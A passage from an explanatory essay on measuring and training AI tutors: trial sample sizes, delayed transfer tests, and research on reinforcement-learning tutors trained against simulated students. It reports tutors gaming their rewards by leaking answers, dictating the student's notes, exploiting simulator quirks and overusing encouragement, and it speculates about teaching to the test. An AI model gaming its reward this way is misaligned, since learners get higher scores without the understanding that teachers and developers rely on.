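where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 5.8. A trial looking for an effect of 0.4 then needs about 570 pupils per group, or 23 classes. For an effect of 0.1, it needs about 9,100 pupils per group, or 364 classes. This helps explain why the replication of the Florida trial of mixed practice, with 51 classes in total, couldn't clearly distinguish an effect of 0.18 from zero.

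Assigning pupils individually, as Harrison and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem, but pupils may talk to each other. If someone in the AI group explains electrolysis to a friend in the control group, the friend's score goes up and the AI's apparent effect goes down.

### Where the noise comes from

Long delays and unfamiliar problems increase noise in several ways. The simplest is that each person answers few questions. If a single question has a reliability of 0.2, the reliability is 0.5 for a test of four such questions, 0.71 for ten and 0.83 for twenty. But a good far-transfer question takes time to read and think about, and a teacher may give researchers only 15 minutes.

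The Tennessee trial of the NUMI tutor is an example of this problem. Its delayed test had four questions, one for each type of exercise, and each pupil had practised two of the types. Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with AI were 3.2 percentage points ahead on one of the practised types. This is an effect of only 0.07 standard deviations on a single question that about 40% of pupils get right, and detecting it reliably would take about 3,600 pupils in each of the two groups. The trial had more than 6,000 pupils, but they were divided among four groups.

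A lesson also helps more with some questions than with others. Suppose Tutor B's learners outscore Tutor A's by 5 points on average across all possible far-transfer questions, but their lead varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the test has four questions, the choice of questions alone adds a standard error of 10 ÷ √4 = 5 points. An unlucky set could erase B's lead, and testing a million learners wouldn't help, because they would all answer the same four questions. With 25 questions, this error falls to 2 points.

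Another problem with far-transfer questions is that nearly everybody may fail them. Suppose a lesson improves learners' grasp of a topic by 0.4 standard deviations. On a question that half of people would otherwise get right, this raises the share of correct answers to about 66%. On a question that only 5% would get right, it raises the share to about 11%, because most learners improve but still can't solve it. Detecting the change takes about 155 people per group with the easier question and about 350 with the harder one. Piloting the questions would catch the worst cases. Markers could also give partial credit, for instance to a learner who asks how many cyclists wear helmets but doesn't finish the argument.

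Events during the delay, such as illness or extra help, add further variation even when random assignment stops them from favouring one group. Some people also take the test later than others. Only 61% of Contractor and Reyes's returning students came back exactly seven days later. A missed week of school can affect a whole class at once, which is another reason to have both groups in every class.

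Dropout does more harm when it differs between groups than when it only shrinks the sample. In the Medly trial, 929 pupils took the first test and 644 took the last one. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group lost 27.7%, so about 1 in 13 of the Medly pupils who took the final test might have dropped out if they had been in the control group. If those pupils were the group's highest scorers, a rough calculation suggests that leaving them out would cut the effect from 0.33 to about 0.18. If they were its lowest scorers, the effect would rise to about 0.48. Both figures assume that scores follow a bell curve and that no pupil dropped out because of Medly. The estimated benefit stays positive across this range, but the range doesn't include ordinary sampling error, and the trial can't show what Medly does for pupils who would have dropped out of either group.

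Dropping people who don't seem to have tried can introduce a similar bias. *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice*, the Tennessee trial's analysis plan, treats pupils who answered no questions or finished in under three minutes as possibly not serious. But a frustrating tutor might make pupils give up, and excluding them would then hide one of the tutor's effects. The plan sensibly keeps these pupils in the main analysis, excludes them only as a check, and tests whether the number of them differs between groups.

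### Getting more information from the same people

Testing people before the lesson is usually the cheapest way to reduce the number of people a trial needs. Final scores vary partly because some people knew more to begin with, and a statistical model can use the baseline scores to remove that variation. If baseline and final scores correlate at r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, a trial looking for an effect of 0.1 needs about 800 people per group instead of 1,570. With r = 0.4, which may be more realistic when the final test is far from the lesson, it needs about 1,320.

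Adjusting for the baseline in this way is better than subtracting it, because subtraction combines the noise in both scores. If their correlation is below 0.5, the difference is noisier than the final score alone. The Tennessee trial's main outcome was also a difference, between each pupil's scores on the practised and unpractised topics. Each score came from only two questions, so the two are unlikely to be closely correlated, and the subtraction may have made a small effect harder to see.

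Subtracting the score on one topic from the score on the other also works only if the topics are equally hard. The plan checks this by comparing pupils' scores on the topic they hadn't practised. Northcutt and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using each of their two exam versions as the pre-test for some people and the post-test for others.

For tests with many questions, Trattner recommends a model that treats people and questions as two separate sources of variation. For each answer, it estimates:

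log-odds of a correct answer = practice condition + distance from the lesson + baseline score + person + question

The "person" term accounts for some people being better than others at everything, and the "question" term for some questions being harder for everyone. The model can also let the effect of practice vary with distance, and from one question to another if there are enough questions. An analysis that ignored all this might treat 100 people answering 16 questions as 1,600 independent results, making the estimate look far more precise than it is. Log-odds are hard to interpret, so Trattner advises converting the results back into percentage points.

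A model can't make up for having too few questions, but matrix sampling can add more without lengthening the test. If everyone answers the same six questions, and the effect varies between questions by 10 points as before, the choice of questions adds an error of about 4.1 points. If people instead answer different sets of six from a pool of 60, the error falls to 1.3 points.

Researchers can also pay participants to stay in the trial. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back for the second.

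### What else such tests cost

These tests need many new questions. Northcutt and colleagues hired former exam writers to produce theirs, because old GRE questions might have been in AI models' training data. They needed 108 questions, in two 27-question versions for each of two subjects, for an immediate test of fairly conventional skills. A developer who wanted 20 questions at each of three distances from the lesson, plus another 60 for the baseline, would need 120 and would have to try them out first.

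Participants' time is the larger expense. Each session in that trial took about two and a half hours, so the analysed sessions alone took more than 6,000 hours. At Contractor and Reyes's rate of $50 a person, a trial that could detect an effect of 0.1 would cost about $157,000 in attendance payments. Schoolchildren don't need to be paid, but testing them takes up their teachers' lesson time.

A comparison group also has to go without something that might help. Pupils in the Medly trial's control group couldn't open the relevant lessons for four weeks, which seems acceptable, since they could revise in other ways and the school could give them access afterwards. Withholding a promising tutor for a year before an important exam would be harder to justify. Trattner adds that researchers should use simulations rather than take a tool away from people who would normally have it when making real,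 high-stakes decisions. In a fact-checking study, people may also need to hear that a claim is false before the delayed test, even if this affects their scores. Comparing two tutors avoids most of these problems, because everybody gets one.

Then there is the wait. Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment in the spring of 2025 with GPT-4o, a model that newer ones had long overtaken by the time of their October 2026 revision. Harrison and colleagues point out that a trial can be perfectly sound and still describe a product that no longer exists. They suggest running small randomised trials repeatedly and combining the results. Ten trials with 157 people per group have as much statistical power as one with 1,570, provided that the effect doesn't change much from one version to the next. If it does, the average may not describe any of them. (The wait is also a problem for anyone who wants to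 train a tutor on the results.)

### How rare these tests are

Given the cost, it isn't surprising that few researchers run them. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models and classified each by the strongest claim about learners that it could support:

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
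| How a component or a single response performs | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching, as judged by a rubric or reviewers | 49 |
| What happens next in the task or conversation | 17 |
| Measured learning by real people | 9 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

Only 10 of the 88 studies measured whether people learned anything, and only one met the review's criterion for transfer or delayed retention. Adak and colleagues warn against treating the other 87 as failures, since many were about something else, such as how to simulate a student. The 34 studies that reported some result for the learner or the task are a fairer comparison, but still only one of them met the criterion. The reviewers counted doubtful cases as not meeting a criterion, and they covered only conversational tutors, which leaves out some experiments with general chatbots.

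Contractor and Reyes's list of 14 AI trials similarly shows only one with a planned retention test, a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which 69 children learned to program. Children who had used an AI coding assistant did about as well as the others on an immediate test (−0.05 standard deviations). A week later, they scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on a test of modifying code. With about 35 children per group, even a difference that large was only marginally significant.

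## What happens when AI tutors are trained against such tests

Training a tutor on test scores takes thousands of lessons, each followed by a test. Using real learners is too slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly used language models as simulated students. These experiments show which shortcuts tutors learn when the test is easy, and how much a stricter test helps.

### How the training works

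Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the result, and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. When the system is an AI tutor, it discusses a problem with a student, the student takes a test, and a formula turns the result into a number called the reward. The training program then adjusts the tutor slightly and repeats the process.

In one common method, the tutor has eight separate conversations about the same problem. Suppose their rewards average 0.5. Training then makes everything the tutor said in a conversation that earned 0.8 a little more likely, and what it said in one that earned 0.2 a little less likely. Training uses no information about why a conversation did well, so it reinforces a clear explanation and a leaked answer in the same way if they earn the same reward.

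### Rewards that are easy to raise

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor another one in mathematics. Later work calls the system TutorRL. The main part of the reward was the student's score on an immediate quiz in its easiest form. After each conversation, the student attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view, and the score was the share of correct answers.

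Other language models acted as judges. If any of them decided that the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful, the reward fell by a penalty, λ. The researchers tried several values:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
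| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor trained with no penalty learned the crudest shortcut, which is to state the answer. It also had the highest success rate of all the trained versions, so a developer comparing only success rates would have chosen it.

A penalty works only if it is larger than the advantage of telling. Suppose telling leads to 90% correct answers and guiding leads to 60%. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the score for telling to 0.7, which is still above the 0.6 for guiding, while a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.4. The developer has to find a suitable value by trial and error, and a larger penalty does not always work better. In this experiment, the tutor gave away more solutions with λ = 1.0 (18.4%) than with λ = 0.75 (10.6%).

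The success rate is also a poor way to compare tutors that rarely give away the solution. Two versions of Google's LearnLM gave it away in fewer than 3% of conversations and raised the student's success rate by less than 5 points. They may have taught badly, or taught well and left the last step to the student. A test on the same problem, with the conversation still visible to the student, can't distinguish between these explanations.

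Rewarding engagement causes a different problem, because a tutor can raise engagement without teaching anything. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a programming tutor that could choose among eight actions, such as giving a hint, setting an exercise or encouraging the student. They assumed that encouragement raised engagement more than any other action but taught nothing. A tutor rewarded only for engagement chose encouragement 25.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a tutor rewarded only for mastery.

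A third tutor's reward was weighted 50% on mastery, 30% on engagement and 20% on whether the action suited the student. It chose encouragement even more often, 32.6% of the time, probably partly because the components of the reward had different scales. Encouragement could earn up to 0.72 points through the engagement component, while a typical step forward in mastery earned about 0.5 points through the mastery component, so mastery didn't have half of the influence despite its 50% weight.

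This simulation shows that adding a learning score to a reward may not stop a tutor from exploiting the rest of the reward. It did not clearly show that the simulated students learned less, because the differences in mastery were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It also can't show that encouragement is useless, because the researchers built in that assumption, and they point out that real encouragement may keep a struggling student going.

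### A stricter test for a simulated student

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test itself. Their system, EDUARDO, comes from ETH Zurich and works as follows:

1. **Pre-test.** A simulated student attempts a problem 16 times without a lesson. Training never changes this student, so the tutor can't make it start from a lower score.
2. **Conversation.** The tutor helps the student with a similar problem, in up to 11 messages. The tutor doesn't receive the solution and has to work it out.
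3. **Masking.** The program replaces everything the tutor said with the word "(hidden)" and keeps what the student said.
4. **Post-test.** The student attempts the pre-test problem 16 times, with only its own side of the conversation in view.
5. **Gain.** The program compares the two scores.
6. **Pass-fail conditions.** Another language model checks that the tutor made no factual errors and did not hand over the solution.

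In one pair of problems, the tutor helps the student find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and on the test the student has to find the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The method is the same, but the answers are 53 and 50, so remembering the first answer doesn't help.

The formula for the gain is:

gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

If the student solves the problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 10 of 16 afterwards, the gain is (0.625 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. Without the division, a lesson could earn only a small reward if the student already solved the problem in most attempts. If the score falls, the program uses the difference without dividing it.

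A tutor that fails either condition gets a reward of −0.2, whatever the gain. The rule against handing over the solution also covers naming the key method before the student has tried anything. The program reduces positive rewards if the tutor's messages or private reasoning run too long.

EDUARDO's test is therefore an unassisted test of near transfer with no retention interval. The student can use its own notes during the test, so a tutor can get the answer into those notes by stating it and asking the student to repeat it. Macina and colleagues saw tutors do this during development. They also saw conversations in which the tutor said nothing useful and the student improved by working alone. The check for factual errors now also rejects tutors that dictate the student's words or never try to teach.

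### Did the stricter test stop the tutor from telling?

The researchers retrained a small version of the tutor several times, leaving out one part of the design each time. An automatic scorer also compared each tutor's replies with those of human teachers in recorded lessons.

| Version | Gain | Conversations that handed over the solution | Replies rated above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
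| Full design | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No pass-fail conditions | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| No masking | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| No new problem in the test | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

(The 13% is unreliable because 27% of that tutor's messages were empty, and an empty message can't give anything away.)

Without the pass-fail conditions, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but its measured gain was almost the same. All four gains differ by at most 0.02, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.04 on each. Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem had removed the advantage of handing over the solution but had not made it score worse than teaching, so training did not discourage it.

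This complicates the thesis that delayed, unassisted and far-transfer tests make shortcuts less worthwhile. A stricter test can remove a shortcut's advantage without stopping the tutor from using it. To stop it, real teaching has to score higher than the shortcut, or someone has to forbid the shortcut directly.

The result may not carry over to people, though. A language model can reread its notes perfectly, so a solution it copied is as useful as one it worked out. People usually remember a solution better when they have had to produce it themselves, so a delayed test without notes might have rewarded the tutor for making the student do the work. EDUARDO had no such test, so this is a guess.

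Macina and colleagues conclude that the pass-fail conditions determine whether the tutor hands over the answer, while testing on a new problem affects how it teaches. Their figures suggest that the new problem affects both, since testing on the original problem instead raised the share of handovers from 31% to 47% even with the conditions in place. But they trained each version only once, at one model size, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

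The gain was also a weak measure of tutoring quality in general. Two tutors that handed over the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still had gains of 0.13 and 0.14, largely because the student improved through its own attempts. The tutor with the 83% rate was a version of TutorRL, whose researchers had counted such leaks in only about 5% to 25% of conversations for versions trained with a penalty. The later count used a different judge and set-up, so leak rates from different papers shouldn't be compared.

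### What training strengthened and what it removed

The largest version of EDUARDO changed its teaching style considerably. The researchers classified its moves in 100 simulated tutoring situations and compared them with those of the same model before training:

| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
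| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |

In one situation, a student has to say which of two number sequences is arithmetic. Katie's adds 2 each time, and Tom's doubles. The trained tutor asks what the key difference is, and the student explains it. The untrained tutor explains the difference and tells the student to choose option B.

Asking for justification makes sense under this reward, because the student can use only its own written reasoning in the test. The researchers describe it as a discovery, since it isn't part of the reward, but the tutor's instructions during training strongly hinted at it by stating that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words.

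The tutor explains less after training, which may not be entirely good, since questions alone can be an undesirable difficulty for a beginner. One condition penalizes naming the method too early, so training may have made the tutor too reluctant to explain.

With training, the share of moves that set the student independent work also fell to 0%. Teachers value such moves, and they gradually withdraw help so that a student can manage without it on later problems. In EDUARDO, each conversation covers one problem and the test follows immediately, so any benefit to later problems doesn't affect the reward. A tutor that sets independent work in its last messages gains no reward from it and loses the chance to get more useful reasoning into the student's notes.

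The same would happen to anything else whose benefit comes after the test, such as reviewing last week's topic. Rewarding the tutor for a whole series of lessons could fix this, but if one score covered ten problems with 11 tutor messages each, training would have to identify which of the 110 messages had helped.

### What a simulated student can't show

No human learner took part in training or testing EDUARDO. In its most impressive result, an automatic scorer rated the largest version's replies above a human teacher's 89% of the time. This result measures whether the replies look like good teaching.

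*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) gives some reason to distrust such ratings. The study had 16 language models rate transcripts of American primary school mathematics lessons and compared these ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils learned that year. The models' ratings were closer to each other's than to those of expert observers, and were often higher for teachers whose pupils learned less. Combining several models made this worse. A short transcript is a noisy guide to a year's teaching. EDUARDO's scorer may also do better because it was trained specifically to rate tutoring, but a high rating from a model can't substitute for a test of learners.

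The simulated student can also have quirks that the tutor learns to exploit. For example, language models often answer better after writing out their reasoning, so a tutor might raise its reward by repeatedly saying "go on". The empty conversations that Macina and colleagues saw during development look like an example of this. Adak and colleagues warn that an easily exploited simulator may reward a tutor for the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing. Testing the finished tutor with a different simulated student, as the ETH researchers did, can catch quirks specific to one model but not quirks that all language models share.

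A more realistic simulator might help. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulators on the records of 60 real learners of chess, English writing and mathematics. It scored each simulator on fidelity (how closely its answers match the student's own) and responsiveness (how often it corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance). In chess, the simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time and corrected mistakes after guidance 91% of the time. GPT-5.4, prompted to play the same students, scored 23% and 72%.

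The 91% doesn't show that the simulators respond as real players would. A language model wrote the chess guidance afterwards, so the players never saw it and we don't know how they would have reacted. A simulator scores higher when it moves to the correct answer. A real player may read a good hint and still blunder, but a simulator that reproduced this would score lower. High responsiveness could therefore mean that the simulated student is too easy to teach.

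Yang and colleagues also used a simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding it when the simulated player improved a bad move after reading its advice. Competitive players then rated the advice:

| Training | Advice with no misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 |

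Accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.6% when the tutor was trained with a poor simulator, but that is a difference of three ratings out of 74 and could easily be chance. The tutor trained with a good simulator, StudentSim, was more accurate, but it also had two additional rewards, one of which penalised advice that described the board wrongly. That penalty may explain much of its accuracy, and the comparison can't separate the penalty's effect from the simulator's.

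The chess reward relied on an easy test, because the simulated player reconsidered the same position while it could still see the tutor's advice. The experts rated the advice, but no one tested whether it improved a learner's chess.

Neither system models forgetting. EDUARDO's student has no memory beyond the text in front of it, and Yang and colleagues leave modeling forgetting for future work. A developer could build a forgetting curve into a simulated student and test it after a simulated month. The tutor would then learn to teach in whatever way scores best under that curve, which would help real learners only to the extent that they forget in the same way.

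### A trial with real students

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, optimised a smaller part of a tutor and tested the result on real students in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and chatbot, which avoided giving answers until the student had made a serious effort. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem for a random half of the students, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

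The algorithm estimated how well each student had started the topic, how good they could become and how quickly they learned. It updated these estimates using signs such as how many serious attempts a problem took and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just answers. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the highest predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in it.

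The course ended with a written exam taken without digital devices. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained about 0.22, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

The researchers say 0.15 could equal six to nine months of schooling. This conversion is doubtful because it compares results on an exam built around one course with pupils' yearly progress on much broader tests.

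The gain is better evidence than a rise in a simulated student's score. The algorithm was designed to raise its own estimate of what students knew and received no reward for their exam results. It could choose only among four levels of difficulty, so it could not leak answers or coach students for the exam. Restricting what a system can do makes gaming harder but also limits how much the system can improve.

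Students with the adaptive sequence completed about as many problems as the others but spent more time and made more attempts. A statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement, although the researchers caution that they didn't assign engagement at random. In this trial, engagement rose when students got suitable problems, but the simulation with encouragement shows that this doesn't justify rewarding engagement directly.

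The exam came at the end of the course, so it doesn't show what students remembered after teaching stopped. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial shows the value of choosing problems well but not whether the chatbot helped.

### Why not train on delayed human scores?

The most direct approach would be to reward a tutor for what real people can do a month after a lesson. The first difficulty is time. A typical EDUARDO training run had 100 rounds of 256 conversations and took 10 to 12 hours. If the test results for each round took 30 days to arrive, the run would take more than eight years. Running the rounds in parallel would be faster, but the tutor couldn't use the results of one round to improve its lessons in the next.

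Human scores are also sparse. EDUARDO's student answers each question 16 times from a fresh start, which gives a fairly stable success rate. A problem is unfamiliar to a person only on the first attempt, so each question gives one right or wrong answer per person, and delayed tests add noise to it.

The hardest problem is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to a result. TutorRL gives each conversation one reward and applies it equally to everything the tutor said. If the tutor's third message clears up a confusion, its seventh contains a misleading analogy, and the student does well, training reinforces both messages. Over many thousands of conversations this error mostly averages out, because misleading analogies turn up more often in conversations that go badly. A few hundred human scores would not be enough for that. When the test comes a month later, the score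 also reflects homework, other lessons and explanations from friends.

Adak and colleagues describe two ways to make credit assignment easier. Developers can score each message immediately, for instance by predicting whether the student's next answer will be correct. This gives the tutor much more feedback, but it goes back to rewarding immediate performance and is easier to game. They can also restart a conversation from a particular message and see how it tends to end. That works with a simulated student but not with a person, who can't forget the rest of the lesson.

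### Predicting late scores from early ones

Economists face a similar wait when they study how a training programme affects people's careers. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early results to predict a later one. In a Californian job-training experiment, it used people's employment over the first six quarters to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than that of an estimate using the full nine years of data.

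For a tutor, the method would have three steps. A developer would first collect early and late scores from some learners, then fit a model that predicts the late score from the early ones:

index = expected score after a month, given the early scores and what the learner knew beforehand

In later trials, the developer would measure only the early scores, calculate the index and compare the tutors. The early scores could include an unassisted quiz, a "what if" question and an explanation in the learner's own words.

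A cruder version multiplies a single early score by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of practice in industry, calls this an "autosurrogate". If half of a lead usually remains after a month, a 10-point lead today becomes a predicted lead of 5 points. This method can never reverse the order of two tutors, so it fails when the tutor that leads early would fall behind later, which is when a delayed test would be most useful.

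The full index needs stronger assumptions than random assignment alone. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two others. Surrogacy means that, given a learner's early scores and starting point, knowing which tutor they had doesn't help predict their late score. Comparability means that early scores predict late scores in the same way for new learners as for those used to build the index.

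Surrogacy can fail badly in learning. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, students who reread the material remembered more after five minutes than students who practised recalling it, but much less after a week. Among students who study in the same way, those who recall more after five minutes probably also recall more a week later, so an index built from such students would have wrongly favoured rereading. An index built only from later test scores would also have missed the effects of good kindergarten classes, which faded from those scores but reappeared in adult earnings.

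Better early measures can repair some of these failures. An index that included how often each student had practised recall could have predicted the right order. But a tutor rewarded for raising that index could ask learners to recall trivial things, such as a word the tutor had just used. Recall attempts would then increase without the lasting memory that used to accompany them, so training would have broken the relationship on which the prediction depends, as in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. This argument is an inference from the index's assumptions, not a finding from an experiment in which a tutor gamed such an index.

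The method has worked for choosing among business policies. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates based on an index were indistinguishable, after the first month, from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing a policy to maximise early revenue directly did not detectably beat the existing policy. This is encouraging for a developer choosing between a few finished tutors, but training a tutor on the index would put far more optimisation pressure on the index.

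A developer who does this would still need to give some learners the real delayed test after each major round of training. If the index rose from 60% to 75% while scores on the test after a month stayed at 60%, the extra 15 points would be prediction error that training had probably exploited. The developer could then rebuild the index from the new results, but the next round of training would begin optimizing against that version too.

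## How an AI could still teach to the test

Even if a developer solved all these problems and trained a tutor on what real people could do a month after a lesson, alone and on unfamiliar problems, the tutor could still learn to raise scores more than it raised understanding. It could do this by leaking questions or keeping weak learners away from the test, but also through the content and timing of its lessons. Shortcuts in the lessons can work even if the questions stay secret and everybody takes the test. There are at least six such shortcuts, and the evidence for them ranges from statewide test results to pure conjecture.

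### Coaching for the whole test family

Test authors tend to reuse the same kinds of examples. Someone writing unfamiliar problems about base rates will think of football cameras, spam filters and cycle helmets, and next year perhaps of airport scanners and seat belts. A tutor can therefore prepare learners for such questions without seeing them. Lessons that include similar examples lead to higher scores, so training makes those lessons more common. Tutor A might have its learners practise a dozen arguments like the helmet one (most people who caught flu had been vaccinated, most accidents happen close to home). The helmet question would then test only near transfer.

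Some of this is good teaching, because varied examples help people transfer an idea. It becomes a shortcut when learners improve much more on the kinds of problem these authors write than on other problems that need the same idea.

Schools seem to do something similar. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) analysed maths and reading tests from three US states under No Child Left Behind, a law that required states to test pupils. A few skills predictably accounted for a large share of the marks, and pupils did better on skills that had carried more marks in earlier years. The researchers infer that teachers concentrated on those skills, though they had no data from lessons.

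AI models can also learn a test family when they take the test themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half left out of training. It didn't improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, but those are a weak comparison because it scored close to chance on them. Training on texts that merely resembled MuSR's problems barely raised its MuSR score, so the gain seems to have come from something specific to how those problems work.

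We can only infer that an AI tutor would coach people in this way, but EDUARDO's training would have given it the opportunity. Macina and colleagues had one model write all 8,671 of its test problems by giving existing problems new numbers or a new story while keeping the structure of the solution. A tutor could raise its reward by preparing students for that one kind of change.

One countermeasure is to have several authors with different backgrounds write the questions, and to keep one author's questions out of training. Suppose learners found every author's questions equally hard before training, but afterward score 50% on the held-out author's questions and 75% on the others. Coaching probably accounts for most of the 25-point gap. However, authors from the same field share many habits, so coaching may raise scores on the held-out questions too. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence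 against coaching than a large gap is for it.

Another approach in AI research is to give every model the same practice on a task before comparing them, so that earlier exposure matters less. A school could give both tutors' learners an hour of practice on the test's style of question. But that hour would also teach them something, and the test would then measure nearer transfer for everyone. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adds that, for reasoning tasks, the results can depend heavily on the researchers' choice of practice material.

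### Timing reviews to the test date

A tutor can also raise scores by choosing when learners last see the material. Suppose the test is on day 30. Tutor B teaches on day 0 and reviews on day 7, while Tutor A holds both sessions on day 28. Assume both groups know 80% of the material after their last session and then forget at the two rates from the earlier example. A's learners forget faster because they had no gap between sessions.

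| Day of the test | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 76% | 61% |
| 90 | 27% | 37% |
| 210 | 8% | 20% |

A does much better on the test date but worse two months later. That is fine if pupils need the material only for an exam on day 30, but it is gaming if the test is supposed to show what they will still know next year.

People cram for tests, but it is conjecture that an AI tutor would learn to schedule cramming. It wouldn't be hard, though, because the algorithm in the Taipei trial already chose practice problems by simulating where different sequences would lead. A similar algorithm that optimized for scores on a known test date could learn to schedule reviews shortly before the test because they raise scores.

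A developer can prevent this by closing the tutor a month before the test, but that also rules out useful reviews. Another option is to test different learners on different dates, chosen at random. Two dates may not be enough. If half of the learners in the example took the test on day 30 and half on day 90, A would still average higher, 52% to 49%. Adding a third date, day 210, would put B ahead by 39% to 37%. But each extra date leaves fewer learners for the others, and more people drop out before the late ones. A tutor that stays open could also send reminders every few days indefinitely, which would keep scores high on any date while the learner stayed subscribed.

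### Test technique

Suppose the medical-test problem offers four answers: 15%, 50%, 90% and 95%. A confused learner might pick 90%, which is the detection rate, or 95%, which is the share of healthy people who test negative. Tutor A could teach its learners to choose the smallest number. They could still do this months later without help, and it would work just as well on the problem about football cameras.

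Researchers call this sort of skill test-wiseness, which *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* defines as the ability to recognise the right answer without using knowledge of the subject. Carelessly written questions reward it. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* gives the example of a five-option question about a sick patient, in which three of the options are low, normal and high blood sugar. One of those three must be true of anybody, so a student can rule out the remaining two options without reading about the patient.

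Such flaws are common. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* examined 1,925 questions by 50 university teachers and found only 29% free of flaws. Among the multiple-choice questions, 23% had implausible wrong options and 15% had grammatical clues. The longest option was correct in 21%, close to the 20% expected by chance with five options.

The best-known evidence comes from the SAT, the American college admissions test. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave undergraduates the test's reading questions without the passages, and the students still scored well above chance. The researchers concluded that the task substantially measured things other than reading comprehension. Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994, and Katz's group defended its conclusion in *The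 SAT Reading Task in Question*.

Students who did well without the passages also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, so they probably relied partly on vocabulary and general knowledge, which a tutor can't teach as a quick trick. Education Week (1994) describes a study of the revised SAT in which Powers and Wilson gave 350 high school juniors the questions without the passages. The juniors beat chance but did worse than students who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions.

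Questions written by AI can have the same weakness. In WGU Labs' *Test-taking savvy isn't knowledge*, 12 technology students answered AI-written questions about nursing or primary teaching. Each question had three options, so guessing would give 33%, but the students averaged 67%. Removing the question and leaving only the options made little difference. One question's options included both "fixed mindset" and "growth mindset", which suggested that one of them was correct. The study was tiny, and a few students said they knew a fair amount about teaching. But its method takes few resources, and test authors could use it to find questions that people can answer from the options alone, then rewrite them.

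Open questions remove this problem, but somebody has to mark the answers, and a tutor can teach to the marking scheme. Suppose the scheme gives credit for noticing that the base rate matters. Tutor A could have its learners begin every answer with "It depends how common this is in the first place", which would earn the mark on questions about cameras, helmets and much else. If a language model does the marking, a tutor could also exploit its biases. Wang and Huang point out that automatic evaluations often favour longer answers, so a system trained on them learns to be long-winded. A tutor trained on its learners' marks might similarly teach them to be long-winded.

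There is no direct evidence of an AI teaching to these tests, but tutors can score higher when they know the marking criteria. Macina and colleagues had a language model grade several AI tutors before and after telling them the criteria. On "rigour", Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.48 to 0.92 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.31 to 0.83. The criteria describe good teaching, so the tutors may have taught better, but we can't tell from the grades how much of the rise came from better teaching and how much from matching the grader's wording.

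One check is to take a learner's answer, write a plain version and a polished version with the same content, and see whether the grader marks them differently. Wang and Huang's model turns such a difference into a prediction. For each quality, it divides the weight that effectively drives the system by the quality's true importance:

distortion index = λ × (weight in the evaluation ÷ true importance) + (1 − λ)

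Suppose λ is 0.5 and polish has a true importance of 0.1, but the grader gives it a weight of 0.5. The index for polish is 3, compared with 1 for a quality that the grader weights correctly, so the model predicts too much effort on polish. The developer could then correct the grader before training starts, but only for qualities that somebody thought to vary. Using a second model to check the grader helps less than it seems to, because the two may share the same biases, as Adak and colleagues warn.

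### Rules that work only on the test

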